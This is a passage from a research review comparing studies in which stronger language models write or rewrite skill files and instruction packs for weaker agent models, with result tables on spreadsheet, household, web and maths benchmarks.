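Among the untrained mentors, the larger one always did better. Qwen 4B was also tested with skills it wrote itself, a control that many studies lack. It gained 5.1 points on AppWorld from skills it wrote without training and 9.1 from DeepSeek's, and on BFCL-v3 it gained 7.3 and 15.0, respectively. This is good evidence that a stronger author can help a weak executor, even when the skills are written in response to that executor's own failures.

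The mentor also invents the practice tasks, so some of the difference may come from DeepSeek inventing more revealing tasks rather than writing better skills. Training made more difference than size, since the trained 4B mentor beat DeepSeek in every row. Similarly, Tam and colleagues' trained tool writer matched a larger one.

But a second experiment suggests that a much stronger author may not write a better skill. In *Trace2Skill* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 wrote a spreadsheet skill from Qwen runs, and Qwen3.5-122B scored 68.0% with it. The model scored 69.8% with a skill it had written from its own runs, a difference that could easily be chance on 200 tasks. The paper describes the runs given to GPT-5.5 only as "Qwen traces". If they came from the 122B model, the two skills differed only in who wrote them.

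The two findings are consistent if the author's writing ability matters mainly up to a certain level. A 4B model may misread a failed run or describe a fix badly, while a 122B model may handle both tasks well enough that GPT-5.5 can add little. Agent Workflow Memory similarly found that a simple program's workflows worked as well as GPT-4's when successful runs were already available. The 122B model is also a fairly strong executor, and a weak one might still have benefited from GPT-5.5's version.

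### Two Qwen models in both roles

Ni and colleagues also tested Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B as both author and executor. The author model attempts 200 spreadsheet tasks. Separate copies of it each read one trajectory and propose an edit, and the model merges the edits, keeping those that recur. Changing the author therefore also changes the model that produces the trajectories.

The skill starts either from Anthropic's human-written spreadsheet pack or from a draft that the 122B model wrote without attempting any tasks. These are the success rates on 200 new tasks, averaged over three runs:

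| Starting file | Executor | No skill | Starting file alone | Improved by 35B | Improved by 122B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pack | 122B | 27.7 | 48.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Anthropic's pack | 35B | 19.0 | 9.7 | 29.7 | 30.8 |
| Draft by 122B | 122B | 27.7 | 26.2 | 34.5 | 40.2 |
| Draft by 35B's larger sibling (same draft) | 35B | 19.0 | 20.2 | 24.5 | 35.7 |

The larger model's skills did better than the smaller model's in all four rows. They also did better when the models learned only from failures or only from successes. That covers all 12 comparisons, though many of these share the same runs. The 35B model did at least as well with the larger model's skills as with its own, and scored 11.2 points higher with them when both models started from the draft. This agrees with the spreadsheet results in *WikiSkill*.

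On its own, Anthropic's pack raised the 122B model's score by 20.7 points but lowered the 35B model's by 9.3. The edits fixed this drop regardless of which model wrote them. The most common edits were instructions to recalculate formulas after writing them, to use a library that preserves the workbook's structure, and to reopen the file to check the target cells.

The larger author's advantage didn't carry over to other tasks. On two sets of questions about tables, its spreadsheet skills did better in 14 of 24 comparisons and the smaller author's in 10. In the paper's headline result, which comes from this test, the 122B model gained 57.7 points over the draft with a skill that the 35B model had written from its failures. It gained only 9.1 points with a skill that the 35B model had written from its successes, so a single transfer result is weak evidence of which model is the better author.

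On DocVQA, each model did better with the skill it had written itself. The 122B model gained 22.3 points from its own skill and 7.7 from the 35B model's, while the 35B model gained 18.8 from its own and 17.2 from the 122B model's. The larger model wasn't the stronger author on this task, since the 35B model scored slightly higher when neither had a skill.

### Learning from both models' runs

*MemCollab* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, can use lessons from a larger model's runs on maths and programming problems. The larger model is Qwen2.5-32B, and the lessons are short pieces of advice that the system retrieves for similar problems.

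| Source of the lessons | MATH500 | GSM8K | MBPP | HumanEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.2 | 85.4 | 47.9 | 42.7 | 57.1 |
| 7B model's runs | 60.0 | 86.2 | 50.2 | 42.7 | 59.8 |
| 32B model's runs | 50.6 | 86.6 | 48.6 | 34.1 | 55.0 |
| Contrasts among the 7B model's runs | 58.4 | 85.6 | 52.5 | 73.3 | 67.5 |
| Contrasts between the 7B and 32B models' runs | 67.0 | 87.4 | 57.6 | 74.4 | 71.6 |

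The small model did worse on average with lessons from the 32B model's runs alone than with no lessons. On MATH500, it scored 9.4 points lower with the 32B model's lessons than with lessons from its own runs, a gap of about three standard errors on 500 problems. The losses compared with no lessons are less certain. The researchers suggest that lessons from one model's runs include that model's habits, which don't suit another model.

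The last row uses both models' runs on the same problem. A model compares the preferred run, usually the 32B model's, with the other one and writes down what the preferred run got right and which mistake to avoid. For each new problem, the small model receives only lessons from comparisons that included its own runs.

This raised its average score by 14.5 points. Contrasting the small model's own runs with each other accounted for 10.4 of those points, and bringing in the larger model added the other 4.1, with a gain of 8.6 on MATH500. The larger model's runs were therefore useful when the system compared them with the small model's attempts, although they were of no use on their own.

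In *Socratic Skill Learning* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026), the weaker model, or student, attempts the task and writes the skill while an expert model guides it. The student can question the expert's advice and test it before writing anything down. On 155 test cases, the researchers' measure of usefulness was 0.801 with these skills, 0.761 with an adapted version of the method from Ni and colleagues, and 0.723 without a skill. Across three pairs of models, guidance during practice also worked better than having the expert write the skill or teach the student afterwards. The student's attempts show which mistakes it needs to be warned about, and the expert can supply a method when the student doesn't have one.

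## Rewriting a skill for the weaker model

A strong model can also adapt an existing skill to a weaker model. Lan and colleagues start with public instruction packs that help a strong model, and compare its runs with a weaker model's. The strong model then rewrites the packs to address the differences. This method, which they call Skill Transfer, changes only the packs, not the weaker model.

### Packs that help strong models and hurt weaker ones

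Lan and colleagues use SpreadsheetBench, OfficeQA and DABench, a set of data-analysis questions that the agent answers by writing and running code. Their strong models are GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-122B. The original packs raised these models' scores in all five tests, by 1.3 to 8.5 points, but lowered the weaker models' scores in six of eight tests. For example, GPT-5.4-mini solved 48.0% of the spreadsheet tasks without a pack and 39.5% with one. Most of the six drops could individually be due to chance. The clearest drop was on DABench, where Qwen3.5-2B solved 29 of 150 tasks without the packs and 11 with them.

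The spreadsheet pack is the same Anthropic pack that helped a larger Qwen model and hurt a smaller one in the study by Ni and colleagues. The other packs come from third-party public collections. It isn't clear how much of each pack a model wrote, so the losses are evidence about published packs in general, not about packs written by strong models.

*SkVM* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in three harnesses and found that unmodified skills lowered scores on 15% of tasks. The share was 7% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 25% for Qwen3-30B. Some scores would fall by chance even if the skills did nothing, but one case has an obvious cause. A skill for making slides recommends PptxGenJS, a JavaScript library. The small model Devstral-small mistook the library for a command-line program and kept running commands that didn't work. Without the skill, it used a Python library and scored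 95 out of 100. Opus and Gemini 3 Flash both scored 100 with the skill.

### How Skill Transfer compares two runs

Lan and colleagues suspect that packs leave steps implicit. A strong model inspects a workbook before editing it and checks the result afterwards, even when the pack omits these steps, while a weaker model skips them. These omissions resemble the blind spots in *SkillMentor*, but Lan and colleagues identify the missing steps from the strong model's successful runs.

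The strong model gets up to five attempts at each of 20 training tasks, and the method keeps only the tasks that the strong model solves. The weaker model then attempts the same tasks. Next, a strong model turns each pair of runs into two lists of steps. Every step gets one of six roles (setup, execute, validate, recover, output or other) and a short label for what the agent did. The model labels both runs together so that it describes the same action in the same words.

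To measure how far the runs differ, an algorithm pairs up their steps without changing the order of either list. The cost of a pair depends on what the two steps share:

- the same role and label: 0
- the same role but different labels: 0.5
- different roles but the same label: 0.75
- different roles and labels: 1

Each unpaired step also costs 1. The edit distance is the total cost of the cheapest alignment, and dividing it by the number of steps in both runs gives the normalised distance:

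Normalised distance = edit distance / (steps in strong run + steps in weak run)

In the paper's example, each run has five steps and the edit distance is 4.0, so the normalised distance is 4.0 / (5 + 5) = 0.40. This invented pair of runs, based on the task of totalling sales by region, has the same distance:

| Strong run | Weak run | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Setup: look through every workbook | – | 1 |
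| Execute: total the cleaned figures | Execute: total the raw cells | 0.5 |
| Validate: compare with the grand total | Validate: check that the script finished | 0.5 |
| Recover: convert text to numbers | Recover: delete rows with errors | 0.5 |
| Output: save a workbook | Output: save a text file | 0.5 |
| – | Other: describe the result at length | 1 |
| Total | | 4.0 |

A distance of 0.40 is close to the maximum of 0.5 for two runs of five steps. The distance can't exceed 0.5 because pairing two completely different steps carries a penalty of 1, which is smaller than the penalty for leaving both unpaired.

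The distance measures only how much the runs differ. To find what to change, a second agent, the diagnoser, looks for steps that the weaker model skipped, did badly, did in the wrong order or added without success, and for packs it failed to open. It must cite evidence from the runs, and it then groups similar gaps across tasks and writes a hint for repairing each group. A third agent, the patcher, edits the pack.

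The weaker model tries the tasks again with the edited pack, and the cycle repeats up to six times. If a gap persists after an edit, the diagnoser has to propose a different kind of instruction instead of rewording the old one. At the end, the method keeps the version with the best validation score.

### A patch for superficial checks

One gap concerns how GPT-4.1-mini checks its spreadsheets. An earlier patch had successfully taught the model to recalculate formulas, but it often stopped there. In one run it only confirmed that the file existed, and in another it checked cells D4 to G4 when the task concerned D3 to G3. The diagnoser found the problem in seven failed tasks and proposed a stricter check, shortened and reworded here:

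> After recalculating, reopen the saved workbook twice, first to check the formulas and then to check the visible values. Look at the cells named in the task, the first and last edited rows, and one row in between. Also look at a cell that should not have changed. If anything is wrong, repair it and check again.

The new wording specifies which cells to inspect and when the agent may stop. The earlier patch required the model to check its work but allowed a check that couldn't reveal the mistake.

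### Results for the weaker models

The table gives the percentage of test tasks each model solved. The last column compares the rewritten pack with no pack, because a gain over the original pack could come partly from undoing harm the original did.

| Benchmark | Weaker model | No pack | Original pack | EvoSkill | Skill Transfer | Gain over no pack (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | GPT-4.1-mini | 15.5 | 25.5 | 36.5 | 48.5 | 33.0 |
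| SpreadsheetBench | GPT-5.4-mini | 48.0 | 39.5 | 50.0 | 51.5 | 3.5 |
| SpreadsheetBench | Qwen3.5-4B | 22.0 | 15.5 | 17.0 | 26.0 | 4.0 |
| OfficeQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 17.1 | 8.6 | 14.3 | 18.6 | 1.5 |
| OfficeQA | GPT-5.4-mini | 21.4 | 14.3 | 27.1 | 30.0 | 8.6 |
| DABench | GPT-4.1-mini | 74.7 | 68.7 | 79.3 | 80.7 | 6.0 |
| DABench | GPT-5.4-mini | 77.3 | 81.3 | 86.0 | 86.0 | 8.7 |
| DABench | Qwen3.5-2B | 19.3 | 7.3 | 13.3 | 22.0 | 2.7 |

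The rewritten packs beat no pack in all eight tests, but the median gain is only 5.0 points. The 1.5-point gain on OfficeQA is one extra task out of 70. Only the 33.0-point gain is far larger than chance could produce, though eight gains out of eight would be unlikely if the packs did nothing. Lan and colleagues emphasise the gains over the original packs, which run from 4.7 to 23.0 points. For GPT-5.4-mini on spreadsheets, the original pack had lowered the score by 8.5 points, so the rewritten pack's 12.0-point gain over the original is only a 3.5-point gain over no pack.

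EvoSkill, a baseline method from Alzubi and colleagues, proposes edits based on the weaker model's failures, without using a strong model's runs. In its original tests, Opus 4.5 wrote skills for itself, and its score rose from 60.6% to 67.9% on OfficeQA and from 26.6% to 38.7% on SealQA. The 67.9% came from merging skills from several runs, and the best single run reached 65.8%.

EvoSkill improved on the original pack in all eight of these tests, but in three it still did worse than using no pack. Skill Transfer beat EvoSkill in seven tests and tied it in one, perhaps because the strong model's runs supply something the weaker model's failures don't. But Lan and colleagues don't name the model that wrote EvoSkill's edits, so the gap could also come partly from different models writing the edits. They also didn't have a weaker model diagnose the gaps and patch the packs, which would show how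 much the method depends on a strong model.

### A better pack for the strong model too

On SpreadsheetBench, the packs rewritten for weaker models also helped the strong model, GPT-5.4. It scored 59.0% with no pack, 67.5% with the original pack, 76.5% with the pack rewritten for GPT-4.1-mini, and 81.3% with the one rewritten for GPT-5.4-mini.

The pack was intended for GPT-5.4-mini, but it improved that model's result by only 3.5 points over no pack, compared with 22.3 points for GPT-5.4. The gap between the two models grew from 11.0 points without packs to 29.8 when both used the pack. Lan and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.4 performs the implicit steps inconsistently and becomes more reliable when the pack states them.

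Besides spelling out missing steps, the edits corrected a rule that was too broad. Anthropic's original pack requires the agent to always write formulas instead of calculated values, while the version for GPT-5.4-mini allows calculated values when the task calls for them. That version also adds recipes for particular problems, such as averaging the last few entries in a row with gaps. Corrections and recipes like these could help any model.

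The distances give mixed support for the idea of implicit steps. Skill Transfer brought the weaker model's procedure closest to the strong model's in seven of eight tests. But in four of the six tests where the original pack did harm, it also made the weaker model's procedure more like the strong model's. On spreadsheets, for example, it cut GPT-5.4-mini's normalised distance from 0.227 to 0.111 while the model's score fell by 8.5 points. Following similar steps is evidently not enough if the model carries them out badly.

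Lan and colleagues also tried the rewritten spreadsheet packs on WikiTableQuestions, where the agent answers a question about a table and writes the answer in a cell. On 250 questions, GPT-4.1-mini scored 69.2% with its rewritten pack and 44.4% with the original. GPT-5.4-mini scored 77.6% with its rewritten pack and 75.6% with the original, a difference of five questions. The GPT-4.1-mini result is good evidence that the edits work beyond the original benchmark. But there are no scores without a pack, so some of the gain may again come from undoing harm caused by the original pack.

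The researchers name two limits. The method needs a strong model and a set of tasks it can solve, because without them there is no successful run to compare with. The method also can't fix a lack of ability, only a faulty procedure.

### Missing steps or ignored instructions

Weaker models may fail even when the skill states the step. In *Evolving to Match Capabilities*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models human-written skills for 607 tasks. Every model gained a little on average, and the gains showed no clear pattern by model strength. They then selected 103 cases in which a skill helped stronger models much more than weak ones. In 86% of the weak models' failed runs on these tasks, the model broke a requirement stated in the skill.

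This suggests that adding more text is often the wrong fix, though it doesn't rule out implicit steps, because a skill can state a requirement without explaining how to meet it. The most common problem was that an agent stopped after an error or tried to call something that wasn't a tool, such as a file format. Other agents did only part of what the skill required, or worked on its examples instead of the task.

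Yang and colleagues turned these findings into fixed instructions for rewriting skills. Each requirement should name an action, its target and a condition for being finished, and the skill should end with an independent check. They then had several models rewrite the skills without seeing any runs. The table shows the weak models' average scores out of 100:

| Who rewrote the skills | Qwen3.6-Flash | Gemma-4-E4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Average |
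|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 52.9 | 2.9 | 32.3 | 29.4 |
| The weak model itself | 47.6 | 5.6 | 28.0 | 27.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.3 | 13.9 | 30.3 | 33.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60.2 | 11.9 | 30.7 | 34.3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 62.6 | 13.8 | 37.4 | 37.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 61.6 | 17.0 | 37.4 | 38.7 |

Rewrites by each of the four strong models beat the weak models' own rewrites for every executor. The strong and weak models had the same instructions and original skills, so this is fairly direct evidence that a stronger author helps. The detailed instructions also mattered, since replacing them with a single sentence lowered scores with Kimi K3's rewrites by 5.1 to 6.0 points.

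The result has two weaknesses. The rewriting model saw the task on which the executor would use the skill, so it was preparing the skill for one known task rather than for a library. Each model also ran each task only once per condition. When the researchers later reran Gemma with the original skills, it scored 10.4 instead of 2.9, which would remove about half of its apparent 14.1-point gain from Kimi K3's rewrites.

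Weak models could improve their own skills when they saw what had gone wrong. After five rounds in which the models were given the same instructions, the previous run and the test's output, Qwen3.6-Flash's score rose from 52.3 to 64.4, Gemma's from 10.4 to 14.7 and Qwen3.5-9B's from 31.4 to 36.6. These scores come from repeated attempts at the same tasks, so they don't show that the revised skills would work on new ones.

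### What an untested rewrite can lose

A rewrite can also remove the most useful parts of a skill. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) had six models repeatedly try to improve expert-written skills without any tasks or results to learn from. Each model then used its own versions. On SkillsBench, the average score fell by 7.1 points after one rewrite and by 14.6 after thirty. All six models ended with lower scores than they had with the original skills.

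Repeated rewriting kept most of the points the models could produce on their own and dropped much of what only the expert had supplied. Guo and colleagues found this by having each model write ten skills on the same topic without access to the expert's. After thirty rewrites, 84.2% of the expert's points that appeared in all ten remained, compared with 23.1% of those that appeared in none. Restoring this second group recovered most of the lost score on SkillsBench.

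Marking these points in the original skill, without changing the expert's wording, and asking the agent to include them in its plan raised scores by 4.8 points on average. This suggests that some of the benefit of a rewrite may come from drawing attention to instructions already in the skill.

Kimi K3 also rewrote skills without feedback, but its versions helped. It rewrote each skill only once, working from the task and from instructions based on weak models' failures. Yang and colleagues had also selected tasks on which the weak models gained little from the original skills, so a bad rewrite could do less harm. For ordinary use, it is safer to test each new version and keep the old one if the old one does better, as Skill Transfer does.

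### How detailed a skill should be

Spelling out every step can itself hurt a weak model. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill is Not One-Size-Fits-All*, wrote the same household skills at three levels of detail. The concise rule for searching a room takes one sentence. The moderate version adds when to apply it, and the detailed version gives numbered steps, exact commands and an example. These are the percentages of ALFWorld tasks completed:

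| Model | No skill | Concise | Moderate | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 17.1 | 16.4 | 20.0 | 12.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 32.1 | 27.9 | 25.0 | 17.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 37.9 | 36.8 | 42.1 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 36.4 | 40.7 | 41.4 | 42.9 |
| Gemma3-4B | 10.7 | 12.1 | 8.6 | 0.0 |
| Gemma3-12B | 7.9 | 15.7 | 9.3 | 15.0 |
| Gemma3-27B | 21.4 | 36.4 | 35.0 | 44.3 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that no simple rule links a model's size to the best level of detail. Still, the three largest models did best with the detailed skills, and the three smallest did worst with them. Qwen3-8B lost 15.0 points and Gemma3-4B failed every task. The researchers found that Qwen3-8B often solved tasks in a short, direct series of actions without skills, and that the skills made it explore and deliberate too much.

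Small differences in the Qwen rows mean little, because the scores for individual task types are consistent only if the concise and detailed versions were tested on a slightly different mix of tasks from the other two conditions. The Gemma models seem to have had the same mix in all four conditions, and they show the same tendency.

This seems to conflict with the idea that weaker models simply need more explicit steps. Skill Transfer's long patches worked for GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-mini, but they raised the two small Qwen models' scores by only 2.7 and 4.0 points. A very small model may need fewer instructions, chosen to address its particular mistakes.

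### Searching for a version that suits each model

Yu and colleagues' method, Model-Aware Skill Alignment (MASA), looks for such a version by trial and error. A strong model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reads the weaker model's failed runs and a short profile of its strengths and weaknesses, then rewrites the skills. The first stage revises general skills and keeps a version only if it earns a higher reward across all task types. The second stage tries several lines of revision for each type of task and spends more attempts on the promising ones. The reward for an attempt is

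Reward = success − λ × share of steps that change nothing

where success is 1 or 0 and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the penalty for getting stuck.

The table compares MASA with the original skills and with a single rewrite by DeepSeek, which was given the same profile but didn't test the result. WebShop is a simulated shop where the agent has to buy a product that fits a description. Scores are percentages of tasks completed.

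| Benchmark | Model | No skill | Original skills | Single rewrite | MASA | MASA's gain over no skill (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Qwen3-4B | 17.1 | 20.0 | 27.1 | 31.4 | 14.3 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen3-8B | 32.1 | 25.0 | 27.1 | 57.9 | 25.8 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen3-14B | 37.9 | 42.1 | 44.3 | 64.3 | 26.4 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen3-32B | 36.4 | 41.4 | 45.0 | 65.7 | 29.3 |
| WebShop | Qwen3-4B | 23.0 | 19.4 | 19.2 | 26.4 | 3.4 |
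| WebShop | Qwen3-8B | 4.6 | 6.0 | 4.4 | 28.6 | 24.0 |
| WebShop | Qwen3-14B | 2.8 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 29.2 | 26.4 |
| WebShop | Qwen3-32B | 6.6 | 7.2 | 3.6 | 34.6 | 28.0 |

Most of the improvement came from the search. DeepSeek's single rewrite left Qwen3-8B below its no-skill score on ALFWorld, while the tested versions raised that score by 25.8 points. The smallest model gained least on both benchmarks. On WebShop, the larger models had low starting scores because they wrote long deliberations before acting and ran out of steps. Qwen3-14B did this before 97% of its actions and Qwen3-4B never did. Much of the gain on WebShop therefore came from stopping these long deliberations.

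Gains were smaller on seven sets of questions that require a web search, at 1.4 to 5.9 points over using no skill. The researchers highlight a rise from 12.9% to 61.3% for Qwen3-4B on one of these sets, Bamboogle. But Qwen3-8B scored 68.1% on Bamboogle without a skill and 10.1% with the original skills. Swings that large suggest a problem with the format of the answers more than a change in how well the model searches.

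The finished skills can give different models opposite advice. When a WebShop product isn't available in the right colour, the advice for Qwen3-4B is to leave, because that model tended to guess at similar shades. The advice for Qwen3-8B is to buy the closest match, because that model gave up too easily and the benchmark gives partial credit. Qwen3-14B is allowed a single look before moving on, and Qwen3-32B's skill covers how to recognise "green" in a code such as "d01green". Some of this advice fits the benchmark's scoring better than a customer's needs.

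The paper doesn't show how each model performs with another model's finished skills, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from fitting the advice to one model and how much from finding better advice for all of them. GPT-5.4's large gain from packs rewritten for smaller models shows that better general advice can help substantially.

The search takes hundreds or thousands of practice runs per model, so Yu and colleagues also used examples from it to train Qwen3-4B to rewrite a skill in one pass. They tested it on three ALFWorld task types that were not in its training data. When Qwen3-4B was trained on other ALFWorld tasks, the three larger executors scored 7.4 to 13.2 points higher with its rewrites than with DeepSeek's single rewrites. The lead was only 1.5 to 3.0 points, or one or two of the 68 tasks, when it was trained only on WebShop and web search.

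## How large the gains are, and on which tasks

Skills from a stronger model have raised a weaker model's score by as much as 100 points on one kind of puzzle and lowered it on some other tasks. Most measured gains are between 3 and 35 points. The size of the gain depends on the task, the model using the skill, and how the researchers built the skill.

### The results side by side

The table covers tests in which a stronger model wrote the skills or supplied the runs behind them, and the executor was also tested without skills. It includes *Branch2Skill* (2026), where GPT-5.5 develops a skill from GPT-5.4's runs. GPT-5.5 apparently also edited the files that Yang and colleagues developed on GPT-5.4 with SkillOpt. In both cases the table names GPT-5.4 and gives the gap between it and the executor. The last column gives the executor's score with skills that it wrote itself or that came from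 its own runs.

| Task | Study | Author or source | Executor | Without | With | Gain (points) | Gap closure | Own skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six puzzles, average | Cai and colleagues | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 37.8 | 95.0 | 57.2 | 199% | – |
| Logical deduction puzzle | Cai and colleagues | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.4 | 79.7 | 13.3 | 59% | – |
| Spreadsheets | *WikiSkill* | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.5-9B | 24.3 | 50.5 | 26.2 | 159% | 33.6 |
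| Spreadsheets | *WikiSkill* | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.5-4B | 14.6 | 33.0 | 18.4 | 70% | 21.1 |
| Spreadsheets | Ni and colleagues | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 19.0 | 35.7 | 16.7 | 192% | 24.5 |
| Spreadsheets | Yang and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | 36.1 | 45.5 | 9.4 | 177% | 43.2 |
| Spreadsheets | Yang and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-nano | 23.5 | 26.5 | 3.0 | 17% | 35.4 |
| Spreadsheets | *Branch2Skill* | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | 36.1 | 46.8 | 10.7 | 202% | – |
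| Spreadsheets | *SKILLADAM* | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4-mini | 36.1 | 65.0 | 28.9 | 507% | – |
| Spreadsheets | Lan and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4.1-mini | 15.5 | 48.5 | 33.0 | 76% | – |
| Spreadsheets | Lan and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | 48.0 | 51.5 | 3.5 | 32% | – |
| Data analysis | Lan and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | 77.3 | 86.0 | 8.7 | – | – |
| Websites | Zheng and colleagues | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | 9.2 | 14.1 | 4.9 | 37% | – |
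| Desktop computer tasks | *Work2Skill* | GPT-5.5 | Qwen3.5-9B | 6.3 | 14.1 | 7.8 | 45% | 12.5 |
| Everyday apps | Wang, Yu and colleagues | GLM-4.6 | Qwen3-32B | 27.7 | 35.1 | 7.4 | 23% | – |
| Everyday apps | *SkillMentor* | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.5-4B | 24.4 | 33.5 | 9.1 | – | 29.5 |
| Household tasks | *WikiSkill* | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.5-9B | 34.7 | 70.2 | 35.5 | 196% | 63.4 |
| Household tasks | *SKILLADAM* | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4-mini | 73.1 | 82.8 | 9.7 | 92% | – |
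| Long documents | *SKILLADAM* | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4-mini | 22.1 | 55.8 | 33.7 | 306% | – |
| Long documents | Lan and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | 21.4 | 30.0 | 8.6 | – | – |
| Long documents | *WikiSkill* | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.5-4B | 30.2 | 25.4 | −4.8 | −40% | 28.5 |
| Maths, multiple choice | *Branch2Skill* | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | 14.7 | 36.3 | 21.6 | 98% | – |
| Maths, multiple choice | Yang and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | 14.7 | 19.2 | 4.5 | 20% | – |
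| Programming (HumanEval) | Chang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-7B | 42.7 | 34.1 | −8.6 | – | 42.7 |

Some results don't fit the table. People supplied the skill packs in SkillsBench, and AutoManual has no score for GPT-3.5 without a stored library. In *SkillBoost* (2026), skills developed on Claude Opus 4.6 beat human-written ones for two other models on all four benchmarks. But human-written skills sometimes lower scores, so beating them doesn't establish a gain over using no skill.

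*SKILL-DISCO* reports that GPT-4o's skill library raised Qwen3.5-9B's success rate on ALFWorld by 80.8%, to 98.5%. The paper doesn't make clear whether this gain is relative, which would mean a rise of 44 points from about 54.5%, or in percentage points, which would mean a rise from about 17.7%. A relative gain is more likely, because the same passage reports a gain of 85.3% for Qwen3.5-4B on WebArena. If that figure were in points, the model would have to complete more than 85% of WebArena's tasks, which is very unlikely for such a small model.

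### Why an average would mislead

The same model's score without skills can differ widely between studies. Qwen3.5-4B solved 9.3% of SpreadsheetBench tasks without skills in the tests by Yang and colleagues, 14.6% in *WikiSkill* and 22.0% in the tests by Lan and colleagues. *WikiSkill* uses the same split of tasks as Yang and colleagues, so the harness or its settings probably explain much of the difference between the first two scores. On Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems, GPT-5.4-mini scored 34.8% without a skill in one study and 70.4% in *Branch2Skill*. Many of the gains in the table are smaller than these differences.

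Benchmarks also change. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) compares the current 87-task version of SkillsBench with an 86-task version that an earlier study used. The two versions share 79 tasks, and some of those now have different instructions, skills or environments.

An average would also count some measurements several times. The SkillAdam researchers took GPT-5.4-mini's no-skill scores from Yang and colleagues, and the four no-skill scores in *Branch2Skill*'s test of transfer between models are identical to Yang and colleagues' scores. If those scores are too low, the gains in all three studies are too high. Finally, spreadsheet tasks would dominate the average, since they make up 9 of the 24 rows and appear in 6 of the 12 studies.

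### Gains by type of task

The largest gains are on puzzles that one algorithm can solve, where GPT-3.5 improved by 13.3 to 100 points. But in the experiment by Tam and colleagues, the larger model's tools hurt performance on one group of these puzzles.

On spreadsheets, all nine gains are positive, but they range from 3.0 to 33.0 points. GPT-5.4-mini gained between 3.5 and 28.9 points, depending on the study. The gain seems to depend a good deal on the runs the skill was written from. In *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini wrote one spreadsheet skill from GPT-5.4's runs and another from Qwen3.5-9B's. The skill from GPT-5.4's runs helped all six models that used it, while the one from Qwen3.5-9B's runs lowered GPT-5.4's score by 2.0 points and gave only small gains to the models it helped.

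Much of the evidence comes from SpreadsheetBench, so its grading conventions matter too. For example, SkillOpt's advice to write computed values suits the grader but not someone who wants a working formula. On data analysis, the only other test close to spreadsheets, packs raised scores by 2.7 to 8.7 points compared with using no pack.

Gains on websites, desktop programs and everyday apps are smaller, at 4.9 to 9.1 points in the table. Household tasks show larger gains, though mostly where the executor's starting score was low. The only planning result, from Fang and colleagues on TravelPlanner, is small and ambiguous.

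Results on long documents range from a loss of 4.8 points to a gain of 33.7. In the setup that Yang and colleagues used and *WikiSkill* copied, the harness gives the agent the pages it needs at the start. But Lan and colleagues' agents had to find the relevant table themselves, and GPT-5.4-mini gained only 8.6 points. A skill may help more with reading and reporting a figure than with finding it.

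The evidence is weakest for coding. The loss on HumanEval is about 1.6 standard errors, Hugging Face's tests of its CUDA pack were too easy to pass, and people supplied the software packs in SkillsBench.

A comparison within one study avoids the problem of different baselines. Yang and colleagues tested two kinds of skill file on six models that are smaller or older than GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 wrote the first kind once, from a description of the task, and never revised it. The second kind is the SkillOpt file tuned on each model. These are the average gains in points, with the lowest and highest in brackets:

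| Benchmark | Written once | Tuned on the executor |
|---|---|---|
| SearchQA | 1.3 (−3.1 to 6.6) | 8.6 (3.1 to 19.0) |
| SpreadsheetBench | 3.6 (0.4 to 10.1) | 15.7 (9.3 to 21.1) |
| OfficeQA | −5.4 (−29.6 to 14.5) | 18.5 (1.2 to 33.7) |
| DocVQA | 14.2 (0.8 to 40.9) | 17.5 (2.1 to 49.4) |
| LiveMathematicianBench | 2.5 (−6.4 to 13.3) | 14.1 (4.0 to 29.6) |
| ALFWorld | 9.6 (−7.4 to 31.4) | 25.5 (12.7 to 50.7) |

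On scanned documents, the skill files that GPT-5.5 wrote once, without seeing any runs, helped nearly as much as the tuned files. On spreadsheets they gave less than a quarter of the gain from tuning, and on OfficeQA they lowered the average score. The tuned files helped in all 36 combinations of model and benchmark, while the files written once helped in 26, made no difference in 2 and lowered the score in 8.

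### Four possible explanations

Code may help more than text because it carries out steps the executor would otherwise have to do itself. The puzzle results support this, since GPT-3.5 did much better with GPT-4's functions than with GPT-4's reasoning in words. Comparisons across studies are harder to interpret because the tasks differ along with the form of the skill. Web functions added 4.9 points for GPT-4o-mini, while a text file added 28.9 for GPT-5.4-mini on spreadsheets, where the executor writes its own code. On WebArena's shop, Claude did almost as well with text versions of tested functions as with the functions themselves. The advantage of code is therefore clear only where the executor can't reliably carry out the steps itself.

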